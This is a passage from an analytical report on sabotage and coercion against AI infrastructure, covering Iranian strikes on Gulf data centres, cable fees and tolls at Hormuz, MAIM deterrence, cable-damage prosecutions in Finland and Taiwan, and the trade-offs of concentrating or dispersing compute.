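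Hitting a data centre once is still much less than Iran did. The first 17 hours in the UAE are probably the best guide to what a single hit by an armed movement would achieve. One zone caught fire, some services failed, and most work moved to the other zones. The UAE region failed only with the second hit, and Bahrain's stayed up until its second zone failed in April. Iran had a national arsenal and could keep attacking for weeks, while Gulf air defences were also dealing with attacks on many other targets. The Houthis might manage something similar with Iranian weapons, but they would then depend heavily on Iran's supplies.

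The Houthis would invite retaliation if they attacked a data centre, since the United States has bombed them before over attacks on shipping. An extremist cell has no territory to bomb and could afford small drones, but these would be far less destructive than Iran's. A cell might damage a site or frighten its staff, but none is known to have disabled a large data centre this way.

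## Whether disruption gives bargaining power

Iran's strikes kept two Amazon cloud regions out of service for months, but Iran made no known demand that Amazon could have met to end the strikes. Weak actors have, however, used threats against ships to win payments from shipowners and a truce with the United States. There is no public record of a weak actor winning a concession on AI.

### What a threat needs

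The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", but only if the victim can avoid the harm by complying. The victim has to know what the attacker wants and believe that the attacker will carry out the threat. The victim also has to believe that complying will prevent the harm, because someone who expects to be hurt either way has no reason to comply.

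Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to keep someone from acting, from compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act. Compellence is usually harder because a government that gives in to a demand has to change course publicly, while one that was deterred can say it never meant to attack.

A simple inequality captures most of this. Let *D* be the damage from an attack, *p* the chance of the attack if the target refuses, *q* the chance of it if the target complies, and *C* the cost of complying. Giving in makes sense only if

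*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *D*

A credible threat makes *p* large, and a believable promise makes *q* small. Suppose an attack would idle a large AI campus for 60 days and cost its owner $1.5 billion. If the owner expects a 10 per cent chance of attack after refusing (*p*) and a 5 per cent chance after giving in (*q*), a concession is worth up to $75 million. If it expects 10 per cent either way, a concession is worth nothing, however much damage the attacker can do.

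Even $75 million is probably too high. A company that pays one attacker should expect demands from others, which makes complying more expensive. It can also pay to reduce the damage instead. If the threat is to a transformer, buying a spare for $20 million looks much better than making a $75 million concession.

### Controlling a hub and breaking a link

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a different source of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks such as finance and the internet tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can watch what passes through and cut off particular users. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian system that banks use to send payment messages.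 It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

Control of a hub suits coercion because the controller can exclude one user and later let that user back in, which makes both the threat and the promise believable. Someone who can only break links has much less bargaining power. A cut cable harms everyone whose data it carried, not only the target, and the attacker can't reconnect it when the target gives in.

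Small states can control hubs too, but a bigger ally may decide how they use them. The Netherlands, home of ASML, can refuse an export licence for a lithography machine without damaging anything. The United States has made the most use of this power. Since 2019 the Dutch government has withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China, largely under American pressure.

At Hormuz, Iran can stop one ship and let the next one pass, which is close to controlling a hub. It has less control over the seabed, where it can mostly just damage infrastructure.

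### The saboteur's dilemma

A saboteur who stays hidden avoids punishment, but the target has nobody to bargain with and no reason to think that a concession would change anything, so *p* and *q* in the inequality are about equal. A saboteur who claims the attack and makes a demand can make *p* and *q* differ, but the target then knows whom to punish. American companies own most frontier AI, so the punishment might come from the American government, which can do far more harm to a weak actor than the actor can do to it.

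Some actors escape the dilemma. Iran could openly claim its strikes on Amazon because it was already under bombardment. A state can also deny an attack in public but admit it privately to the government it wants to influence, so some bargaining over sabotage may have left no public record.

Ransomware gangs stay anonymous and still get paid. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid one about $4.4 million in 2021. The gang was selling a key to unlock the company's files, and such gangs have a commercial interest in being known for handing the key over. Someone who has burnt a power cable cannot sell the victim a comparable way to undo the damage.

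The Volcano Group claimed the Berlin blackout of January 2026, accepting some of the risk of doing so, but it could not have negotiated. Its cells act independently, and none of them could promise that the others would stop. No Berlin official could have settled its grievances, which ranged from fossil fuels to golf courses, and any member who turned up to talk would have faced arrest. Secrecy alone doesn't rule out negotiation. The Provisional IRA negotiated with the British government, but it had a chain of command and a political party to speak for it.

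### Iran's fees for internet cables

In May 2026 Iran tried to turn its power to break cables into something more like control of a hub. Iran International's *IRGC-linked media calls for fees on Hormuz undersea internet cables* (2026) describes a plan from Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Foreign companies would have to buy a licence and renew it every year, technology companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would have to operate under Iranian law, and only Iranian companies could maintain and repair the cables. Kamiar's *Iran eyes fees on Hormuz internet cables* reports that Tasnim and another outlet linked to the Guards also suggested monitoring the traffic. The plan therefore included both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe, cutting users off and watching them.

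Mostafa Taheri, a member of the Iranian parliament's industries commission, put the possible revenue at up to $15 billion, which looks far too high. Iranian media cite Egypt as the precedent, but Egypt earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from cables, according to Salem and Tamimi in *Iran eyes a new source of power*. Egypt's cables carry most of the data between Europe and Asia, while those under Hormuz carry less than 1 per cent of international bandwidth. If Taheri meant annual revenue, his upper figure is at least fifteen times what Egypt earns, for a much less important route.

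Iran also had a weak claim to most of the cables. Mauldin wrote in March that operators had laid all the cables in the strait through Omani waters because of long-standing trouble with Iran, but in May he told CNN that two of them run through Iranian waters. Irini Papanicolopulu, a professor of international law at SOAS in London, told CNN that Iran has to respect the contracts for existing cables but can set conditions for new ones in its territorial sea. Operators can avoid those conditions by laying new cables on the Omani side.

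There is no public report of any company paying. American sanctions bar Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon from paying, and Salem and Tamimi suggest that the companies may regard the whole plan as posturing. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to comply can be an advantage in bargaining, since there is little point in threatening someone who can't pay. The sanctions gave the companies that advantage.

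The demand was also vague. Iran's military spokesman announced fees, and state-linked media hinted at trouble for companies that refused, but the published accounts give no price or deadline. Analysts cited in CircleID's *Iran Threatens Subsea Internet Cables in the Strait of Hormuz* doubted that Iran could enforce the fees without intimidation. Because one cable carries data for many companies and countries, Iran could not cut off Google for refusing to pay and spare a customer who had paid for capacity on the same cable.

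In October Iran tried deterrence instead. The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) quotes two Iranian security officials who said that Iran would attack cables if the United States and Israel attacked it again. One said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. The same month Mohsen Rezaei, a top security official, warned that American-linked data centres and AI facilities in the Gulf could become targets.

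This threat is better designed than the fees because the condition is clear and nobody has to pay Iran, so sanctions are not an obstacle. It is also more believable, since Iran has already hit two data centres. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute in Washington told Reuters that Tehran wants Gulf governments and company executives to press Trump over the risk to their investments. If he is right, the Gulf's AI plans give Iran more to threaten, even if the cables matter little to the rest of the world.

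It is hard to tell whether the threat is working. Trump was still weighing new strikes on 26 November, according to *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens* (Benari, 2026). If he decides against them, the threat to the cables will be one of many possible reasons, including oil prices and the danger to American troops. Even complete success would not give Iran influence over AI policy, because Iran would be threatening AI facilities to prevent an attack on itself, without asking anyone to build, train or sell AI differently.

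### Iran's tolls on ships

*Hormuz Is Reopening. Shipping's Old Playbook Isn't* (Morgan, 2026) cites reports that at least two ships paid Iran around $2 million each to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. A new Iranian body, the Persian Gulf Strait Authority, required permits and turned back ships without one. *Ships paying up to $2 million under new maritime services plan* (Press TV, 2026) adds that some owners paid in goods, services or cryptocurrency. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which had an interest in making the scheme look well established.

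Paying the $2 million toll could make sense for a shipowner. A supertanker carries about 2 million barrels of oil, so the toll came to about a dollar a barrel. At the height of the crisis, insurers quoted $10 million to $14 million for war-risk cover on a supertanker with American business ties on its way out of the Gulf. Iran also made a clear demand, backed it with a threat that nobody doubted, and could keep its promise the same day by letting the ship through.

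The United States responded by making it riskier to pay the tolls. It imposed sanctions on the strait authority in May. In June it signalled that it might recover toll payments from Iranian assets, according to Schuler's *Trump Administration Vows to Offset Hormuz Tolls With Seized Iranian Funds* (2026). In July it sanctioned two Iranian "insurers" that it accused of collecting tolls under another name. One claimed to have served 15,000 vessels, ten times the number of ships trapped in the Gulf, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Sanctions Two "Insurers" for Handling Iran's Hormuz Transit Fees*.

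By August, OFAC's *Sanctions Risks of Iranian Demands for Strait of Hormuz Passage* (2026), an alert from the US Treasury's sanctions office, had warned that a ship's owner could face sanctions for accepting Iranian insurance or answering Iranian demands for information, even if the owner paid nothing. The warning also covers foreign companies, and banks that help them could lose access to the American financial system. Underwriters at Lloyd's said that owners who paid Iran might also lose their Western insurance.

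A shipowner therefore had to choose between two chokepoints. Iran controlled the strait, and the United States controlled access to dollars and, to a large extent, insurance. A shipping company can skip one voyage, but it can't operate for long without a bank. This is roughly what Farrell and Newman's theory would predict. It also suggests that anyone trying to extort a large AI company would struggle to get paid, since such companies depend even more on American law and finance than shipowners do.

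Iran continued to seek fees from ships. Ynet's *Iran pitches Gulf states on $40B fee plan* (2026) reports that in June Iran proposed to its neighbours that ships be charged for security, safety and environmental services, and that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, rejected the plan. If the $40 billion was an annual figure, the plan would have required an average fee of about $1.1 million per crossing at pre-war traffic levels. On 23 August a parliamentary commission approved a law on fees, but the full parliament had not yet voted, according to Czuleger's *Can Iran Toll the Strait of Hormuz?* (2026).

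The closure itself won Iran more than the tolls did, although the June deal collapsed within weeks. Under that deal, Morgan writes, Iran and Oman were expected to decide together how to run maritime services in the strait, possibly with charges. That would have been a large concession, because the law of the sea lets a coastal state charge for services it provides but not for passage.

MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) describes the talks that followed in September. By then the American blockade was hurting Iran so badly that Tehran was willing to move its toll demand from the main agreement to a side attachment. Neither government wanted to give up its leverage first. Sources close to the talks said any concessions had to be durable enough for both sides to trust, which was hard to achieve two months after the last deal collapsed.

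Schelling's promise to stop is not credible here. Everyone believes that Iran can keep ships out of the Strait of Hormuz and that the United States can keep up its blockade, but neither country expects the other to hold back for long after getting what it wants. In early October Iran set seven conditions for reopening the strait, according to The National's *Iran says Strait of Hormuz will not reopen* (2026). In late November its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran's position had not changed.

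Iran has leverage in the sense that a superpower keeps negotiating with it over the strait, but nine months of disruption have not produced a lasting concession. In the September talks, Iran's most urgent demand was an end to the blockade, and it also hoped to recover frozen assets. None of the reported demands involved AI.

Gulf governments have done some of what Iran wants without giving in to it. In New York in September, their leaders told Trump that they rejected Iranian control of the strait, but they also pressed him hard for de-escalation. Vatanka's account of Iran's strategy depends on that pressure for de-escalation, although Gulf leaders had many reasons besides their data centres to want peace.

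### What the Houthis' shipping campaign won

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023 and targeted more than 100 over the next year or so. They had a clear demand, that Israel end its war in Gaza and let in more aid, and they paused their attacks when a ceasefire began there in January 2025. This was a well-run campaign by Schelling's standards. Many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa to avoid the attacks, at great expense.

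Israel did not comply. It resumed fighting in March 2025 and continued until October, when the United States and other mediators arranged another ceasefire. The shipping attacks did the most harm to countries with limited influence over Israel, such as Egypt, which lost much of its income from the Suez Canal. A threat that is expensive for many people can therefore have little effect on the one government able to meet the demand.

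The Houthis won a limited truce from the United States. American forces bombed them for more than seven weeks in the spring of 2025, and on 6 May Oman announced the truce. The United States stopped bombing, and the Houthis stopped attacking American ships but did not promise to stop attacking Israel. This was a modest gain, since it mainly ended a bombing campaign that their own attacks had brought about. Still, a movement without a real navy had made the campaign hard enough for the world's strongest navy to sustain that Washington settled for a partial deal.

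The Houthis may also have made money. Sources told a United Nations panel of experts on Yemen that the group was collecting about $180 million a month from shipping companies for safe passage. The panel reported this in 2024 but could not verify it. The Houthis later declared a blockade of Saudi Arabia. Shortly afterwards, in August 2026, they denied planning to charge ships and called their safe-transit service voluntary and free, according to Al-Monitor's *Yemen's Houthis deny plans to impose fees on ships* (2026). If the panel's sources were right, this was the most profitable coercion at sea by an armed movement in recent years, though AI companies were not the ones paying.

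The three cables damaged by a drifting ship in 2024 played no part in the bargaining. The Houthis made no demand in return for leaving cables alone, and a threat to cut them would be weaker than people often assume. Mauldin told Reuters in October that cable capacity through the Red Sea meets about 3 per cent of global international demand and carries about 10 per cent of the traffic between regions. People often quote a higher figure, 17 per cent of all internet traffic.

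### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes the best-known theory of how threats of sabotage might change what states do with AI itself. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that the great powers are already in a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

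Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the possibility of AI far more capable than people. A state that built it first might be able to dominate every other state, and if it lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer too. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop such a project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert interference and, if that failed, go as far as attacking data centres, which are large and hard to protect. Since every government can foresee this, none should make an open bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the stand-off safer by being clear about what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

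A great power mostly avoids the saboteur's dilemma this way. It can state the threat openly because its nuclear weapons discourage retaliation, and it has to attack only if the other side goes ahead. The demand is about AI, unlike any of Iran's demands except the cable fees.

Critics doubt that the demand is clear enough. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state may not be able to tell how close its rival is, especially if the decisive advance is a better algorithm rather than a bigger data centre. It could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack over one that didn't exist. Peter Wildeford (2025) argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that sabotage may not stop a project for long. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, object to the comparison with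 nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a willingness to strike first, and a first strike could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that deterrence can work without perfect information. This seems right, since a government may well hold back because of a one-in-five chance that its rival would attack. But uncertainty also makes it harder for that government to show that it has held back, and a rival that can't tell that it has might attack anyway.

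One successful attack might not be enough to deter a determined great power. A rival would need to stop only the leading project, and losing its main site could delay that project by months. But the company running it could rent replacement chips, particularly if its government treated the project as vital to national security. The rival would probably have to be able to attack many sites repeatedly.

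Minor states can't disrupt AI projects enough to gain bargaining power. Iran's missiles can't reach American data centres, and a small intelligence service is unlikely to know how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough. North Korea is probably the best candidate, because it has skilled hackers and its nuclear weapons would make the United States hesitate to invade. Even so, it would need to damage AI projects badly and repeatedly through computer networks alone, since a missile attack on the United States would be suicidal.

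The other minor states might benefit from MAIM without making threats of their own. If China's threats kept the United States from seeking dominance, or the other way round, a small country would also be somewhat safer. But it would have no say in what would lead either power to act on its threats, and a data centre on its territory could become a target in their dispute.

### What a concession on AI would look like

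Evidence that weak actors have bargaining power would be a documented case in which one of them demanded something concerning AI, threatened physical supplies, and got what it demanded. For example, a technology company might pay Iran's cable fee, or a Gulf government might cancel an AI campus because Iran told it to. Some record, such as minutes, contracts or testimony, would also have to show that the threat was a reason for the decision. Meta's suspension of work on 2Africa doesn't qualify, because nobody had asked Meta to stop and stopping met none of Iran's demands.

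The nearest precedent involves a great power, China, which in April 2025 restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American manufacturers need. In July the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip in China, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the agreement on magnets. Officials also gave other reasons, including keeping Chinese developers on American technology, so the magnets may not have been decisive. But China could restore the supply by issuing export licences, so it could easily offer Washington something in return.

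## Whether law and protection deter saboteurs

Governments would rather prevent sabotage than bargain over it, and several are relying on prosecutions, patrols and tougher laws. Since June 2025, courts in Taiwan and Finland have sentenced at least three sailors to prison for damaging cables. The threat of prison may well deter a ship's crew, but it means little to the Houthis or to an attacker who expects to die. Because accidents cause most cable breaks, faster repair would probably keep more cables working than harsher sentences.

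### Who may act at sea

A country can generally prosecute anyone who damages a cable in its territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. In its exclusive economic zone, which lies beyond those waters and can extend to 200 nautical miles, it controls fishing, oil and gas, but a passing ship answers mainly to its flag state, the country that registered it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every country to make it a crime for its ships to break a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence. But many owners register their ships in small countries that have little reason to investigate a broken cable on the other side of the world.

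The convention also limits who can put a crew on trial. After a collision or "any other incident of navigation", only the flag state or the sailor's own country may prosecute. This protects sailors from facing charges abroad after an accident. The convention doesn't define "incident of navigation", but if dragging an anchor across a cable counts as one, the country that lost the cable usually can't try the crew.

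Prosecutors may therefore have to show intent twice, first to get a court to hear the case and again to win it. Intent is hard to prove because anchors do come loose by themselves, and the only witnesses are usually the people on trial.

### What the courts decided

| Ship and flag | Damage | Where | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eagle S*, Cook Islands | Five cables, December 2024 | Finland's exclusive economic zone | Dismissed in October 2025, revived in August 2026 |
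| *Hong Tai 58*, Togo | One cable, February 2025 | Close to Taiwan's coast | Three years for the captain |
| *Fitburg*, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Two cables, December 2025 | Gulf of Finland, outside Finnish territorial waters | Three and a half years for the captain, who is appealing, and two years and ten months for the bosun |

The *Eagle S* dragged its anchor for about 90 km. The Helsinki District Court called this an incident of navigation and dismissed the case (*Has the Eagle Landed?*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Henrik Ringbom, a Finnish professor of maritime law, complained that any ship with an indifferent flag state could now break cables without consequences.

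The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the dismissal. It held that the alleged crimes took place in Finland because the damage affected the country's power and telecoms there. It accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident, in which case Finland couldn't prosecute anyone for the first cable. But when the Finnish authorities called the ship, the crew falsely said both anchors were up, then sailed on and cut four more cables, which the court said was not an accident (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

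The ruling may not stand. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported in late October that the case was heading for Finland's Supreme Court, which must decide whether to allow an appeal. The three officers have also left Finland, so even a conviction might not put anyone in prison.

Finland kept the *Fitburg* defendants in the country by banning them from travelling. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the Helsinki District Court inferred intent, although prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered or that the bosun had helped to lower it. The anchor's lock worked, the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg, and the drag mark on the seabed reached back to the edge of Russian waters. From this, the court concluded that both men must have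 known the anchor was down as the ship crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline. It also found that the bosun helped to keep the ship moving for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact.

The court also found that the aim was to do as much harm to society as possible. The defendants deny wrongdoing, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). Neither report mentions a finding that Russia ordered the damage. In August, Martin wrote that officials in several countries around the Baltic and North Seas were increasingly confident that the breaks there were accidents, but if the verdict survives the appeal, at least one was deliberate.

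Taiwan had a much easier case because the *Hong Tai 58* was well within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Chiang and Liao (2025), in *The ‘Hong Tai 58’ Case and Criminal Jurisdiction Over Submarine Cable Sabotage*, discuss it as a case about internal waters, where a coastal state's powers are strongest. The ship's electronic chart showed the cable, but the captain had his crew drop anchor in a no-anchoring zone and then let the ship drift. For the Tainan District Court (臺南地方法院), it was enough that he could foresee the damage and accepted the risk, whether or not he wanted to break the cable.

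The verdict came less than four months after the damage, whereas the *Eagle S* case still had no verdict after almost two years. TVBS News' *Court gives 3-year sentence for TPC-3 cable damage incident* (2025) reported that the captain could appeal. He was still in jail the following spring, according to The Maritime Executive's *Taiwan Orders Jailed Chinese Captain to Pay $560,000 for Damages to Cable* (2026).

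Offenders face much lighter penalties for carelessness than for sabotage. In October 2025 a fishing captain damaged a cable off Matsu, even though his navigation system showed the cable's location. He confessed, and the Lienchiang District Court (連江地方法院) sentenced him to three months in prison, which he could convert into a fine of roughly $2,800. A saboteur who can pass for a careless fisherman therefore risks little punishment.

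The sums courts award are also out of proportion to what sailors can pay. The owners of Estlink 2, a power cable that the *Eagle S* put out of service for about six months, are seeking around €105 million from three ship's officers. A claim against the shipowner or its insurer would be more likely to recover the money and would give shipowners a reason to hire carefully.

### Patrols in the Baltic

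NATO began a patrol mission called Baltic Sentry in January 2025, using warships, aircraft and naval drones. It did not prevent the *Fitburg* from dragging its anchor for 130 km almost a year later. The patrols might have discouraged other ships, but any such effect would be hard to detect. If disruptions to Baltic cables and pipelines happened at random and averaged three a year, a little below the recent rate, about one year in five would have no more than one by chance. A single quiet year would therefore be weak evidence that the patrols work.

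There is better evidence that quick detection limits damage. The Finnish appeals court found that the *Eagle S* would have damaged more cables if the authorities had not intervened. Detection also helps prosecutors, because a crew can't easily claim ignorance after a coastguard has told them about their anchor. Both Finnish cases depend heavily on what the crew did after the coastguard first called them.

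Finland practised boarding a ship in September 2026, but no navy can watch every cable. Malcolm and Chapsos note that distance and bad weather make cables hard to guard but also hinder attackers. They consider busy coastal waters and the places where cables come ashore more vulnerable than the open sea.

### New British and American rules

Britain still relies on the Submarine Telegraph Act of 1885, which sets a maximum of five years in prison and a £1,000 fine for deliberate damage. In October 2026 the government proposed up to 14 years and unlimited fines (Martin, 2026, *UK proposes 14-year prison terms for undersea cable sabotage*). The new offences would also protect power cables and gas pipelines. Ministers would gain the power to order telecoms companies to shut off connections (Pearce, 2026, *UK to introduce new laws to protect subsea cable systems*).

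The UK has proposed raising the prison sentence for sabotaging undersea cables from five years to 14. By Frazier's formula for deterrence, this would have the same effect as nearly tripling the chance of conviction. But that chance is small, and a saboteur may not keep up with British sentencing policy. People in the industry told Euronews that stronger rules alone can't prevent widespread disruption (*Why the UK wants to jail undersea cable saboteurs*, 2026). There is no evidence yet of whether the longer sentence works, since it is only a proposal.

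The UK government's *Plan to toughen protections for subsea internet cables amid heightened Russian activity* describes the overwhelming majority of faults as not malicious and attributes up to 97 per cent to fishing or dragged anchors. Most of those probably are accidents, but the reassurance is slightly misleading. The *Fitburg* also dragged an anchor, so the physical cause of a break doesn't show whether it was deliberate.

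The American rules of June 2026 address a different danger. The Federal Communications Commission voted to require licences for companies that operate the terminal equipment that connects subsea cables to American networks on land. It also moved to ban such equipment from China and other countries it considers foreign adversaries. China demanded that Washington withdraw the measures, according to *The new geopolitics of undersea data cables* (Specht, 2026).

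This may make it harder for a hostile government to spy on cables or interfere with them through a supplier. It does not protect cables from anchors, or from groups that don't supply terminal equipment, such as the Houthis or an extremist cell. The faster approval promised to applicants who meet strict security standards may do the most for resilience, if it gets new cables built sooner. Frazier would use cable licences more directly, by requiring each operator to hold a repair contract of at least ten years. That would give owners of repair ships enough certainty to invest in new ones.

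### What grid security standards leave out

American standards for the physical security of the grid date from the Metcalf attack of 2013. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote a standard, CIP-014, which federal regulators approved in 2014. It requires owners of large transmission substations to identify those whose failure could destabilise the wider grid or set off a spreading blackout. The owners must then assess the threats to those sites and write a security plan, and outside reviewers check the work.

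The CIP-014 standard covers only substations that matter to the stability of the whole grid. Most fall outside it, and a substation can do so even if it is vital to a town or a data centre. The standard also lets owners choose their own defences, and it doesn't normally apply to equipment that a data-centre company owns. After the Moore County attack, regulators told NERC to review the standard. In April 2023 NERC advised against extending it to more substations and proposed better risk assessments instead.

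That is a defensible use of limited money if the aim is to prevent regional blackouts, but it means the owner of an AI campus can't assume anyone has a legal duty to guard the substation that supplies it. It is unclear whether the standard deters attackers, because utilities keep the list of protected sites confidential and attacks on large substations are too rare to show a trend.

### The warnings about "anti-tech extremism"

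OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) summarises press reports from May 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and other American agencies had issued bulletins about extremism directed at AI and data centres. The agencies warned of large protests as well as violence, especially in cities such as New York. Critics objected that this treats lawful opponents of AI as suspects, and according to one headline, activism could put people on a police watchlist.

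The danger of violence is real. In June, police arrested five people over an alleged plot to attack a sports event at the White House with explosive drones and guns. Data centres were one of the group's several grievances, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026). In Michigan, a township treasurer resigned over death threats linked to a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, although her board had voted against the rezoning the project needed.

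Opposition to data centres is a very poor indicator that someone is dangerous. A Gallup poll in May found that most Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, which means more than 130 million adults. If a thousand of them were prepared to use violence, that would be fewer than one in 100,000. Peaceful opposition has also been effective. Data Center Watch, a research group, found that opponents blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, far more than any American saboteur is known to have held up.

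Police who treat critics as suspects may also lose useful information. The White House investigation began when a suspect's mother called the police, and German police found 12 devices in September after a tip from the public. People close to opponents of data centres are among the most likely to hear about a plot, and they may be less willing to report it if they expect the police to investigate everyone who attends a meeting.

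### Whom punishment can deter

The threat of prison should deter merchant sailors more than anyone else discussed here, because they have wages, families and licences to lose and have to call at foreign ports. The *Fitburg* sentences should therefore make it harder and more expensive for a government or an armed movement to hire a crew to damage a cable. They do much less to deter the people who hire the crew, as long as those people stay somewhere the court can't reach.

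Police can also arrest members of small cells on land, but the Volcano Group has been active since 2011 despite repeated investigations. The likelihood of being caught deters such a group more than the length of the sentence. Some lone attackers, such as the man who apparently killed himself at the Nevada substation, can't be deterred.

No court is likely to try the Houthis' leaders. American bombing helped win a promise from the Houthis to leave American ships alone, so force can change what an armed movement does, though it costs much more than a trial. Further punishment mattered little to Iran once it was at war, but it should matter more to a regional state at peace.

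### Where faster repair does more

Faster repair limits the disruption from a cable fault, whether the fault was deliberate or accidental. At 199 faults a year and 32 days per repair, faults cause the loss of about 6,400 days of cable service annually. If 1 per cent of the faults are deliberate, preventing all of them would save 64 days, while repairing every cable one day sooner would save 199. Even if a tenth were deliberate, cutting a little over three days from each repair would save as much as preventing all the sabotage. That looks achievable, since Frazier reports that the average repair time fell from 78 days in 2022 to 32 in 2025.

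The sum gives every day and every cable the same weight, but a saboteur can choose a bad moment or break several cables at once. Faster repair still reduces what the saboteur gains, which is why Frazier counts it as a form of deterrence. Neither faster repair nor the threat of prison works against an attacker who can keep repair ships away, as the Houthis did.

The law could prevent more days of lost service by making ordinary seafarers careful than by deterring saboteurs. New Zealand's penalty for breaking a cable applies whether or not the damage was intentional, and Australia, New Zealand and Denmark restrict activities such as anchoring in zones with many cables. These rules cover accidents, which cause most cable damage. The zones also make sabotage easier to spot, because a ship that anchors in one attracts attention before any cable breaks.

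Guards and fencing are worth more around large power transformers, which are much slower to replace than a cable is to repair.

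## Whether the threat concentrates or disperses computing

After Iran damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, AI companies and governments could either gather compute in a few well-defended places with plenty of energy, mostly in the United States, or spread it over more sites and countries so that losing one matters less. Nine months later, the UAE's plan to split up its giant AI campus is the one clear case of dispersal for security, and there is little sign that the largest companies are leaving the Gulf. Most other decisions about where to build still seem to depend on electricity, money and politics.

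### The case for gathering compute

American data center campuses are out of range of the missiles and drones that hit the Gulf. The weak actors who can reach them are mostly small groups. An owner can do a lot to protect a site against such groups with guards, fences, generators and a spare transformer, all of which cost less per chip at a large site than at a small one.

Where data centres need air defence, dispersing them also makes protection more expensive. Soliman describes two ways to protect Gulf data centres: giving each large cluster its own air defences, or relying on the national system that protects cities and bases. He thinks the second could cost more, because a whole country is harder to defend than a few points. A new Patriot battery costs roughly $1 billion with its missiles. Stargate UAE's 1 GW cluster costs $30 billion, so one battery would add about 3 per cent. If the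 same chips were split among ten sites too far apart to share a battery, giving each site its own would add a third. Cheaper weapons can stop drones, so the actual cost might be much lower, but it would still rise with the number of sites.

Training also favours large campuses, since ordinary methods need very fast links between all the chips.

Electricity is the weak point in this case. According to the American Security Project, about 60 per cent of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and limited power supply is the main constraint on construction. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, Pennsylvania and several other states, fell about 6.6 GW short of the reserves it wanted for 2027 and 2028, more than five times what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw. Texas is the only major cluster where forecasters expect enough supply through 2030.

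Even companies that want to stay in the United States are having to look beyond traditional hubs such as northern Virginia. Rosanes (2026), in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, reports that 64 per cent of the American capacity under construction in 2026 is outside those hubs. Developers often choose the new sites for their power and space, despite the risk of tornadoes and hail. Compute can therefore concentrate in one country while spreading out within it.

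### The case for spreading it

A company with more sites needs less spare capacity. The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant design as one that duplicates the whole system, including the chips. Duplicating a $45 billion campus would cost another $45 billion. A company that built four $15 billion sites instead could lose any one and still have $45 billion of working equipment, for an extra $15 billion. With ten sites of $5 billion each, the spare would cost $5 billion.

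Users benefit too, since a local copy of a model keeps working after a country's international cables break. Governments that worry about the United States as well as Iran may prefer to have some chips at home, where a change in American policy can't suddenly cut off access to them.

Large sites also make more tempting targets, so Soliman wants the Gulf states to spread their data centre capacity across more sites. A 50 MW data centre might serve local businesses, and losing it would be a nuisance, but an enemy would know that a 5 GW cluster could hold the systems a government depends on.

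### What four sites do to the odds

Suppose that on any given day a site has a 2 per cent chance of being out of service. A company with all its compute at one site would lose everything for about seven days a year. If it divided the compute equally among four sites that fail independently, the chance of losing all four on the same day would be 0.02<sup>4</sup>, or about one in six million. But the chance that at least one is out is

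1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup> ≈ 7.8 per cent

which is about 28 days a year. The average loss of compute is 2 per cent either way. Dispersal replaces rare total losses with frequent partial ones.

That trade-off is very good for inference because an operator can send queries to the remaining sites. If three sites are enough to serve everyone, users notice a problem only when two or more fail together, which would happen on 0.23 per cent of days, or less than one day a year.

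Spreading training across sites is a poor choice when it needs every site at once, because a 90-day run would lose about seven days instead of two. Loosely linked training lets the other sites carry on when one is out, but Epoch AI estimates that using it across eight sites reduces quality as much as losing a third of the compute. Ordinary training across eight sites, each out 2 per cent of the time, would stop only about 15 per cent of the time, so a company that can afford the fast links is better off waiting for the missing site. The loosely linked method would be better only if each site were out more than 5 or 6 per cent of the time, or if later versions lost less quality.

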